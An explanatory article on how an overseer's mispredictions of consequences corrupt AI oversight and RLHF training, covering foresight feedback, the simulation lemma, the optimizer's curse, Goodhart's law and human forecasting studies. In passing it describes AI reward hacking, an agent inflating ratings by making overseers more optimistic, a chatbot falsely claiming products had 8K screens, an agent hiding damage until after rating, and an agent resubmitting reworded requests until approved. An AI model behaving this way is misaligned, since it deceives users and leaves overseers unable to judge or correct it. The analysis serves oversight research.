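# AI oversight that depends on the overseer's predictions of consequences

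## What does an overseer predict when it judges an AI's action?

AI oversight means rating, approving or blocking what an AI system does. The overseer, which can be a person or another AI model, often has to judge an action before anyone knows how it will turn out, so the verdict rests on a prediction of its consequences. If the prediction is wrong, the overseer may approve something harmful or block something useful. Developers also train AI systems on such verdicts, so errors can carry over into the systems' behaviour.

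A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Suppose a user wants to run a software project that needs a newer version of Python than the one that came with the operating system, and the agent proposes to upgrade the system's own copy. The upgrade would fix the immediate problem, but it may also break package managers and other services that depend on the old version, and repairing them can require reinstalling the whole system. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent in a very similar situation.

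The Python Packaging User Guide's *Externally Managed Environments* warns that using ordinary installation tools on an operating system's Python can "outright break the entire underlying operating system at worst". It recommends a virtual environment, a separate Python setup for one project that leaves the system's copy alone. An overseer who knows this would ask for a virtual environment instead of approving what otherwise looks like a short command that makes an error message go away.

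### How feedback trains an AI system

An *agent* is anything that takes actions in an environment, and its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in a given situation. A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent does. *Reinforcement learning* changes the policy by trial and error so that the agent gets more reward. A simple example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a thermostat that reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many rounds it settles on something like "heat when the room is below 70".

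The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts. Written out, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the horizon, and the discount factor $\gamma$, when it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the horizon ends at the moment the project runs, nothing in the reward counts against a service that fails next week.

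*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is for tasks whose reward is hard to write down. A thermostat's reward is easy to specify, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-kept computer. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores new outputs automatically. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

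Standard RLHF has a horizon of one, meaning that each episode is a single prompt and response, with one score for the whole response. What the response causes afterwards can therefore affect training only if the rater foresaw it when scoring. Developers can use longer horizons for longer tasks, but someone or something still has to supply the rewards.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward without being what the designer wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. An agent never finished the course because it had found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles. The fault was in the hand-written score. RLHF replaces that kind of score with human approval, which can be a better target. But Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point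 out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models can still exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good.

### A judgement as an expected value

In decision theory, the standard way to represent a choice with uncertain results is to give each act an expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 60%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, which averages to 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

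An overseer's judgement of an action $a$ has the same form:

$$J(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,V(o)$$

Here $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability the overseer assigns to outcome $o$ given action $a$, and $V(o)$ is the value the overseer puts on that outcome. Decision theorists often read such probabilities as degrees of belief, which can be far from the real frequencies.

Some invented numbers show how much the verdict can depend on $P$. Suppose a working project is worth +10 if nothing else breaks, and the whole result is worth −90 if the upgrade later takes down a service. Blocking the upgrade is worth 0. An overseer that puts the chance of breakage at 4% calculates 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 90 = +6 and approves. If the chance is really 20%, the correct figure is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. The verdict changes at 10%, so a moderate error in the predicted chance of breakage can lead the overseer to approve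 an upgrade it should block.

Few overseers do this arithmetic, and the formula is a crude description of human psychology. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) think it unrealistic that people hold probability distributions over whole sequences of events. They suppose instead that people judge by the features they believe an AI's behaviour to have ("the project runs", "the system is stable"). The expected-value form is still useful because it separates what the overseer wants from what it expects. It also makes clear that good reasoning doesn't guarantee a good verdict. As the economist Manski (2004) notes in *Measuring Expectations*, the usual axioms of rational choice do not restrict what a person expects, so an overseer can satisfy all of them and still approve the upgrade.

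### Three faults that can produce the same rating

A bad rating can come from wrong values, from a wrong belief about what the AI has done, or from a wrong prediction of what will follow. We can keep the numbers above and add that a virtual environment would be worth +6, since it carries no risk to the system but takes more work to set up and maintain.

| Overseer | Action it thinks it is judging | Believed chance of breakage | Value it puts on breakage | Score |
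|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound judgement | System upgrade | 20% | −90 | −10 |
| Wrong values | System upgrade | 20% | −10 | +6 |
| Wrong belief about the action | Virtual environment | 0% | −90 | +6 |
| Wrong prediction | System upgrade | 4% | −90 | +6 |

An overseer with *wrong values* predicts an action's harm well enough but doesn't care much about it. Casper and colleagues include evaluators with harmful biases in this group, along with those who deliberately add bad ratings to the training data.

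A *wrong belief about what the AI has done* concerns the action itself. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding it and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Such mistakes are partly due to partial observability, meaning that the evaluator sees only some of what happened. But a full view doesn't always help. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who can see every line of a mathematical proof but lacks the competence to say whether it is correct. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

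The fault that matters here is a *wrong prediction*, where the overseer knows exactly which command the agent wants to run and would hate to lose the services, but doesn't expect to lose them. A wrong prediction is not always clearly distinct from a wrong belief about the action. A reviewer who overlooks a security hole, for example, has misread the program and also mispredicted what happens when somebody attacks it. One rough test is whether a complete and accurate account of the action would correct the rating. If the overseer would still approve, and its values are sound, the error is in the prediction.

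All three faulty overseers in the table return +6, so we can't tell from that number which fault produced it. Economists have faced the same problem when interpreting people's choices. Manski illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of values (pure self-interest and a strong concern for fairness) with three sets of expectations about which offers the second player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half. Two of those four are purely selfish and expect that the second player would probably refuse a low offer.

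The mistake can also make people look indifferent to things they care about. Manski found that if a researcher wrongly assumes that young people consider their own ability when they forecast the returns to schooling, the researcher may conclude from their choices that they don't care about those returns. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an everyday example of the same ambiguity, in which someone walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that passes a closed noodle shop. This person may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or may have wanted to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route.

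Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function (what the person wants) and a "planner", which is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, biases included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. They argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude such implausible ones, because some of them are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. If an overseer approves the Python upgrade, its ratings alone can't rule out that it wants the services to break.

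Nobody would seriously believe that, because people bring assumptions about one another that the ratings don't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some such assumptions are unavoidable. Manski recommends asking people directly what probabilities they assign, as well as recording their choices. An overseer that approves the upgrade and puts the chance of breakage at 4% has shown where its error lies, provided it really used that figure.

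### Foresight and hindsight feedback

*Foresight feedback* is a judgement the evaluator gives before the outcome is known. *Hindsight feedback* is a judgement the evaluator gives after seeing the outcome, real or simulated. A user who gives the agent five stars as soon as the project runs is still giving foresight feedback, because the result that matters hasn't happened yet. If the user rates the agent a month later, after the package manager has broken, that rating is hindsight feedback.

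Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the foresight value of an interaction as the utility that the person expects under their own beliefs once the interaction is over. In simplified notation this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

where $z$ is the person's state of mind after the exchange, $b$ is their belief about the state of the world, and $EU$ is the utility they can expect from there. The weak point is $z$. The AI's own output has just helped to shape it, so an AI system can raise its rating by making the person more optimistic, with no improvement in what actually happens. An agent that adds "this is a routine upgrade" to its proposal has changed $z$ and left the computer's prospects where they were.

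To give hindsight feedback, the evaluator can wait for the consequences or look at a simulation of them. A simulation needs a *world model*, which is whatever a person or system uses to predict what will follow from an action. Liang and colleagues use a language model for this and keep the original exchange out of its prompt, so that the AI's sales talk can't influence the simulated result. The simulator then makes the prediction instead of the evaluator, and may be better or worse at it. Real hindsight covers only what happens before the evaluator gives a rating. If the service fails after a month, a rating given after a week still depends on foresight about that failure.

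Hindsight also helps distinguish the reasons behind the three identical ratings. We can show the overseer the broken services and ask it to rate the action again. Its rating should drop if it had predicted wrongly, but an overseer that never cared about the services will still approve. An overseer that thought the upgrade was confined to a virtual environment would also lower its rating, so we have to tell it what the agent really did before showing it the damage.

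### Where the prediction enters

Even rating an answer, which the overseer can read in full, involves prediction, because much of the answer's value depends on what the user then does with it. Liang and colleagues study shopping advice, among other things, and score a customer's outcome as 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product that lacks the feature they required. One of their chatbots told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products on offer had one, when neither did. A customer who rates the advice at the end of the chat can only base the rating on how much they expect to enjoy the purchase.

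The forecast is more obvious when an overseer scores one step of a long task. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model such a judgement as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

which is the reward collected so far plus the evaluator's estimate $V(s_T)$ of what is still to come from the point reached. (This $V$ values a position in an unfinished task, where the $V$ in the expected-value formula valued an outcome.) Somebody who watches part of a chess game and cares only about who wins will still approve of capturing the queen, because it usually leads to winning. If a training method takes that approval for a goal in itself, it produces a player that wants queens. The same can happen with plain mistakes about the world. In Marklund and Van Roy's other example a robot on a small grid has to reach a treasure, and a person approves of its walking off the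 left edge in the false belief that it will reappear on the right. A learner that assumes the person knows the grid will infer that the left edge is valuable. There is some evidence that people do rate this way: Marklund and Van Roy point to an earlier RLHF experiment in which the reward functions learned from human choices reflected rewards that people anticipated, as well as those already earned.

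An overseer that has to approve a pending action can still prevent the harm, but it can learn little from the action's present state. The Python command is valid, the user asked for the project to run, and the command will make it run. The only objections to it concern its later consequences. The overseer also has to predict what happens if it refuses, since a blocked agent will do something else or get stuck. With the numbers in the table, an overseer that puts the chance of breakage at 4% should be indifferent between the upgrade and a virtual environment, since each has an expected value of +6, but an overseer that can only answer yes or no to the upgrade never makes that comparison.

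Choosing between research plans requires the most far-reaching predictions. The overseer has to predict, perhaps months ahead, whether the experiments will work and whether the results will be worth having. Usually only the chosen plan is carried out, so the overseer can't see afterwards how the other would have turned out. Manski observes that students trying to forecast how much an education will earn them face the same inferential problems as the labour economists who study the question, and those economists disagree. The overseer is in a similar position, because much of what it needs to predict is what the research is supposed to find out.

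## How does a mistaken prediction turn into mistaken oversight?

A mistaken prediction does harm only if it changes which action the overseer approves or rewards, so an overseer can be badly wrong about where an action will lead and still give the right verdict. Whether the mistake changes the verdict depends on the alternatives, and a change becomes more likely as tasks get longer and as the overseer, or a training process, compares more options.

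### Only errors that change the ranking matter

This example reuses the Python upgrade with slightly different invented numbers. The upgrade is worth 10 if all goes well, breaking the system subtracts 100 from that, and the virtual environment is now worth 8. An overseer that puts the chance of breakage at $p$ values the upgrade at $10-100p$, which is more than 8 only if $p$ is below 2%. In this example the true chance is 20%, so the upgrade is really worth −10.

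| Believed chance of breakage | Score for the upgrade | Choice | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −50 | Virtual environment | +8 |
| 5% | +5 | Virtual environment | +8 |
| 1% | +9 | Upgrade | −10 |

The overseer at 60% is off by 40 percentage points but loses nothing. The overseers at 5% and 1% are off by similar amounts, 15 and 19 points, but only the one at 1% picks the upgrade, which leaves it 18 worse off. Grading the three by the size of their errors would rate the overseer that breaks the system as better than the one at 60%.

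In general, suppose option $a$ is truly better than option $b$. Write $v$ for an option's true value and $e$ for the overseer's error, meaning its score minus the true value. The overseer wrongly prefers $b$ when

$$e_b-e_a>v_a-v_b$$

so the errors have to differ by more than the real gap between the options. Here the gap is 18. The overseer at 1% overvalues the upgrade by 19, and the overseer at 5% overvalues it by only 15.

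Whether a mistaken belief causes harm can depend on which options the overseer is comparing. If the overseer at 5% can only allow or block the upgrade, and blocking is worth 0, it will allow the upgrade, which it values at +5. It avoided this error earlier because it could also choose the virtual environment.

In this example, an overseer can also lose far more by underestimating the danger than by exaggerating it. It can lose up to 98 if it underestimates the danger, but at most 2 if it exaggerates and settles for the virtual environment when the upgrade was perfectly safe.

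### Small errors can add up over many steps

The upgrade example has a single uncertain event. An agent's task usually has many, so an overseer who predicts each step fairly well may still predict the final outcome poorly. The *simulation lemma*, a result from reinforcement learning theory, bounds how poor that final prediction can be, given the error at each step.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version of the simulation lemma. They studied an agent that learns a model of its environment by trying actions repeatedly, and they needed to know how accurate the model must be before the agent can plan with it. Their version requires every transition probability to be accurate to within a small margin. Later work instead limits the total error per step, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation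 Lemma*, derive the lemma in that form.

Fix the agent's policy. In state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s)$, while the overseer's world model gives this move the probability $\hat P(s'\mid s)$. Suppose that in every state these errors, added up over all possible next states without regard to sign, come to at most $\varepsilon$. The overseer knows the reward for each step, which lies between 0 and $R$. Let $V(s)$ be the true discounted total of rewards from $s$ onwards and $\hat V(s)$ the total that the overseer's model implies. The lemma is

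$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

To derive it, start from the fact that the value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. This holds for the true world and for the model, and the immediate reward is the same in both, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P\,\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)$$

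The sum with $P-\hat P$ is the damage from one wrong prediction. Every value lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total from earning $R$ at every step forever. Because $P$ and $\hat P$ each add up to 1, we can subtract the midpoint of that range from every $V(s')$ without changing the sum. Each shifted value has absolute value at most $R/(2(1-\gamma))$, so this sum contributes at most $\gamma\varepsilon R/(2(1-\gamma))$.

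The other sum is the error the model still has at the next state. If $D$ is the largest value error in any state, this sum contributes at most $\gamma D$. Therefore

$$D\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma D$$

and moving $\gamma D$ to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the lemma. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how much future value a single misplaced bit of probability can carry, and the other comes from making the mistake again at every step. If the overseer also misjudged each step's reward by up to $\varepsilon_R$, that would add only $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, with a single factor.

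Some illustrative figures use $\varepsilon=0.01$, equivalent to moving half a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. Errors are expressed as fractions of the maximum possible value.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Limit from the lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 4.5% | 4.3% |
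| 0.99 | 100 steps | 49.5% | 33.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 499.5% | 83.3% |

An error of 499.5% is impossible, since values can't be off by more than their whole range. The lemma overestimates the error because its proof counts another $\varepsilon$ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions overlap. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap remains after each step. Their formula gives the last column of the table.

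They also construct a case that reaches this limit. In the running example, it would be a service that earns 1 for every day it runs and nothing once it has broken for good. It has a 0.5% chance of breaking each day, and the overseer believes it never will. Someone checking the overseer's forecast for tomorrow would hardly notice a mistake, but the chance that the service has broken is about 5% after ten days and 39% after a hundred.

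All these figures are for the worst case, in which mistakes always point the same way and nobody repairs the damage. Real errors may do much less damage. Some cancel out, and others concern outcomes that are about equally good. If an administrator could restore the service within a day, the same mistaken forecast would reduce the total value by about half a percent at any horizon.

However, the condition that the errors stay small in *every* state is hard to meet. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes versions of the lemma that measure error only on the model's training data. These versions need an extra term for the difference between the policy that produced the data and the policy being evaluated. An overseer that has learned what to expect from a cautious agent may therefore predict much less accurately once training has changed the agent. The survey also notes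 that some researchers who train agents inside a learned model use *rollouts* (simulated continuations of a task) of fewer than ten steps, because errors grow with the square of the effective horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements have to come from how developers train the world model, rather than from better mathematics.

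An error in a predicted value does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision. Lobel and Parr show that someone who acts on a faulty model loses at most the error on the best plan plus the error on the chosen plan. In the Python example, the overseer at 1% makes no error about the virtual environment and an error of 19 about the upgrade, so it can lose at most 19, and it loses 18. The overseer at 5% correctly predicts the value of the virtual environment and chooses it. Since this is also the best plan, the most it can lose is zero.

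### Choosing the highest score favours overestimates

So far the overseer's errors have been fixed in advance, but choosing among many options introduces a bias of its own. Suppose the overseer scores several equally good options, and each score is right on average. The highest score will still be too high on average, because it usually goes to an option that the overseer happened to overrate.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this as the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\hat v$ stand for scores and $v$ for true values, and let $i^*$ be the option with the highest score and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

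$$\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i'}\;\ge\;\hat v_{i'}-v_{i'}$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the right one holds because no option scores higher than $i^*$. The last expression is the error on $i'$, which is the same option whatever the scores are, and this error averages zero. So the average error on the chosen option can't be below zero, and in practice it is nearly always above zero.

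Its size depends on the number of options. The following figures are for options of equal true value, with independent errors from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1).

| Number of options | Expected error of the top-rated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler give the values for up to ten options. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the value for 100, and a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the value for 1,000. An overseer whose scores are typically off by 5 points will overrate the best-looking of 100 equally good options by about 12.5 points. The error grows slowly with the number of options, reaching only about 4.9 standard deviations for a million.

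If the options are equally good, overrating one leads to disappointment but not to a worse choice. The choice gets worse when a well-understood option competes with many uncertain ones. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* invented an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label that says 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but for each label the reader rolled two twenty-sided dice and added the difference to the true number. The nine labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the reliable box. An overseer comparing a familiar procedure with nine novel plans is in much the same position.

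Smith and Winkler propose correcting each score by treating it as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior estimate, which lowers high scores. If all the scores are equally noisy and share the same prior, they move towards it by the same proportion and their ranking doesn't change. The correction therefore changes the decision only if the overseer knows which scores are less reliable.

#### Shared errors and real differences

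The curse is weaker when all the options share some of their error. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for developing one oil field, which all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the ranking may not change. Their simplest case has two equally good options. If an overseer scores each one either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal chances and independent errors, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overrated by 5 on average. If both scores always err together, the average error is zero. If the errors are normally distributed and three quarters of their variance is common to all the options, the figures in the table above fall by half.

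But an overseer's mistakes may affect only one type of option. An overseer that underestimates delayed breakage will overrate every plan that risks it and judge the safe plans correctly. This error doesn't cancel out when the overseer compares the plans, and it may determine which plan the overseer chooses even if only one plan on the list is risky.

Real differences between the options also reduce the expected error. Smith and Winkler calculated this error for three options whose true values are a fixed gap apart. Their original figures were too low, so the figures below come from their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The gap and the expected error are both in standard deviations of the overseer's errors.

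| Gap between options | Expected error of the top-rated one | Chance that it is truly the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

(With a gap of 0, all three are equally good, so the 33% is only the chance of picking any given one.)

#### Selection at every step

Selection also makes errors accumulate faster over a long task. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, discusses the same bias in decision trees where the analyst takes the best-looking branch at each stage. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the overseer's score for each step has an independent standard normal error. If nobody selects steps by score, overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, and the total is typically off by about 3.2 in either direction. If the agent takes the top-rated of ten equally good actions at every step, the total is too high by 10 × 1.54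 = 15.4 on average.

### Training as a strong form of selection

An overseer might compare only a handful of proposals, but reinforcement learning on its scores samples many outputs, makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and then samples again from the changed policy. If the overseer overrates some kind of action, the policy produces more of it, along with variants that nobody would have thought to propose. The AI doesn't have to know about the overseer's mistake or intend to exploit it. If the AI's output can influence the overseer's prediction, as it could for the sales chatbots studied by Liang and colleagues, training can also reinforce outputs that make the prediction less accurate. A reward model trained on the overseer's judgements may copy the errors and add some of its own.

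This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the better-known wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is the overseer's score, which is meant to track the action's actual consequences.

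Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as in the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: selection leads to situations where the old relationship no longer holds. An overseer may predict the effects of ordinary installation commands well and be lost when an agent proposes a ten-thousand-line script.
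- *Causal*: the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. Projects that keep backups may have fewer disasters because careful people run them, and an overseer that starts to demand backups won't make the others careful.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals breaks it, for instance by hiding the damage until after the rating.

All four get worse with more optimisation, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem especially important for AI.

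Selecting on a flawed score can still be worth doing. Suppose the options' true values and the overseer's errors follow independent bell curves, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively. The top-rated of ten options is then, on average, worth 2.75 more than the average option and overrated by 0.69. With a hundred options, the true advantage rises to 4.49 and the overestimate to 1.12. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form of Goodhart's law. True value keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, although the score barely indicates which of the very highest scorers is better.

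The outcome can be much worse if the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that most are small but a few are enormous. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from an enormous error than from an extremely good option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether selecting too hard for a high score is useless for the goal (*weak* Goodhart) or harmful to it (*strong* Goodhart).

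It also matters which options the overseer overrates. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case where true value can't fall below zero and the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. Selecting for higher and higher scores then drives the expected true value towards zero, and in their example it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. An overseer that can't foresee delayed failures may well make errors of this kind, because it most overrates the plans that do the most delayed damage. However, these results describe the limit of very strong selection, and whether an actual training run gets near that limit depends on errors that are hard to measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice.

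### When wrong predictions do no harm

An overseer that overrates every option by 30 points still ranks them correctly. But if it approves whatever scores above zero, the extra 30 points will let through actions it should have blocked. The ranking can also go wrong if the error is the same for each step rather than for each whole plan. An overseer that overrates every step by 1 point adds 3 points to a three-step plan and 10 to a ten-step plan, so it favours longer plans.

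Short horizons limit the damage from a faulty world model. For a task of $H$ steps without discounting, and with rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr give an upper limit of $\varepsilon H(H-1)/4$ on the value error. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is 2.25% of the maximum value over 10 steps and about 25% over 100. Over a single step it is zero, because the reward arrives before the wrongly predicted next state can affect it. But a calculation with a short horizon leaves out any failure that comes after the last step.

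Having few options reduces the chance of picking one because of a large error, provided the overseer counts every attempt as an option. Suppose the true value of an agent's proposal falls below the approval threshold by two standard deviations of the overseer's error. A single request has a 2.3% chance of being approved. If the agent can reword and resubmit the request, and the overseer's error is independent each time, there is a 90% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts is approved.

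## How well do people predict the consequences of actions and plans?

The examples so far used invented errors. Real forecasting errors can be large, and they are often in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. The best-studied forecasters don't supervise AI agents, but some do a similar job when they predict what an intervention will achieve or rate research plans before anyone carries them out.

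### Forecasts of what an intervention will do

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. Three of the studies were about *nudges*, small interventions meant to change what people do, such as a text message encouraging them to get a flu vaccine. In another, psychologists estimated how likely published findings were to *replicate*, meaning that a repeat of the experiment would find the same effect.

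| What they predicted | Forecasters | Average forecast | Estimate from the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of 53 nudges to exercise | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra gym visits a week | One extra visit every six weeks |
| Effect of 22 text messages about flu vaccines | 24 academics | 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 more |
| Effect of nudges in 14 trials, from a set of 126 | 237 behavioural scientists | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
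| Replication of 44 psychology studies | 76 psychologists | 54% chance | 32% chance |

The forecasts were too high in every row. Bowen also compared them with a rule that predicts no effect for any nudge, and the rule was more accurate than the forecasters in all three nudge studies. In the gym study, the rule's average squared error was 0.03, compared with 6.02 for the practitioners. The psychologists were about as accurate as a rule that gives every finding a 2.5% chance of replicating, and less accurate than one that gives every finding a 50% chance.

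In the fifth study, people scored points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. A group of 213 economists saw the results for three levels of pay and predicted the results of 15 other conditions. Straight lines drawn between the three known results predicted the others at least as well as the economists did. For example, the economists expected that paying people two weeks late would lower scores by 71 points out of about 2,000, but it lowered them by 25.

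Errors like these can badly mislead anyone deciding whether to go ahead with a plan. Based on the practitioners' forecasts, a gym that wanted at least one extra visit a week would have approved the average nudge. But the no-effect rule gives the same forecast for all 53 nudges, so it can't help choose between them, and Bowen's comparison doesn't measure how well the practitioners could pick the best one.

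Bowen suggests several reasons for the optimism. People asked about a nudge focus on it and may forget that work schedules, moods and weather also affect whether anyone goes to the gym. An overseer reading an agent's proposal could easily make the same mistake. Another reason is more specific to behavioural science, whose journals prefer to publish large effects. Even scientists who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points. They seemed less biased than novices, but the difference was not statistically significant.

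### Research plans before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) studied a case closer to AI oversight, because an AI had written some of the plans. In an earlier study, 49 researchers and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas for research on language models. Expert reviewers, who did not know who had written each proposal, rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers'.

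Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. The researchers named the topics they preferred and received a random idea on one of them, so nobody could pick the most promising idea. AI had generated 24 of the ideas, and humans had written the other 19. Each researcher had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They handed in their code and a short paper of at least four pages. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The scores below are on a scale from 1 to 10.

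| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by between 1.0 and 2.0 points on all four measures, significantly more than scores for the human ideas. The human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed, though their overall score fell by 0.63.

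This was enough to reverse the ranking. The AI ideas led by 0.79 points overall before execution and were 0.56 behind afterwards. An overseer who chose by the first scores would have preferred the AI ideas. We can be less sure that the human ideas were better, because the final differences are not significant when each idea counts once. They are significant on most measures when every review counts separately, but several reviews of one project are hardly independent.

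The scores given before execution were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the scores before and after execution, and a moderately negative correlation for the excitement scores of AI ideas.

The reviewers' comments help explain this. Many reviewers of the proposals assumed that the method would work and rated the paper that would result. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and then described what the idea would be worth if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers had the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

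Some reviewers also gave credit for work that never happened. One AI idea included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six doesn't change the main result, so impractical plans explain only a small part of the fall.

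The change of reviewers may explain part of the drop, since the second group may have been stricter or may have reacted differently to a paper than to a proposal. General strictness would have lowered the human scores too, so it could account for the 0.63 points that the human ideas lost overall, but that leaves 1.35 of the 1.98 points that the AI ideas lost unexplained. The fall in novelty scores is harder to interpret. An idea's novelty doesn't depend on whether it works, so some of the difference may come from how the AI's ideas read once somebody else had written them up.

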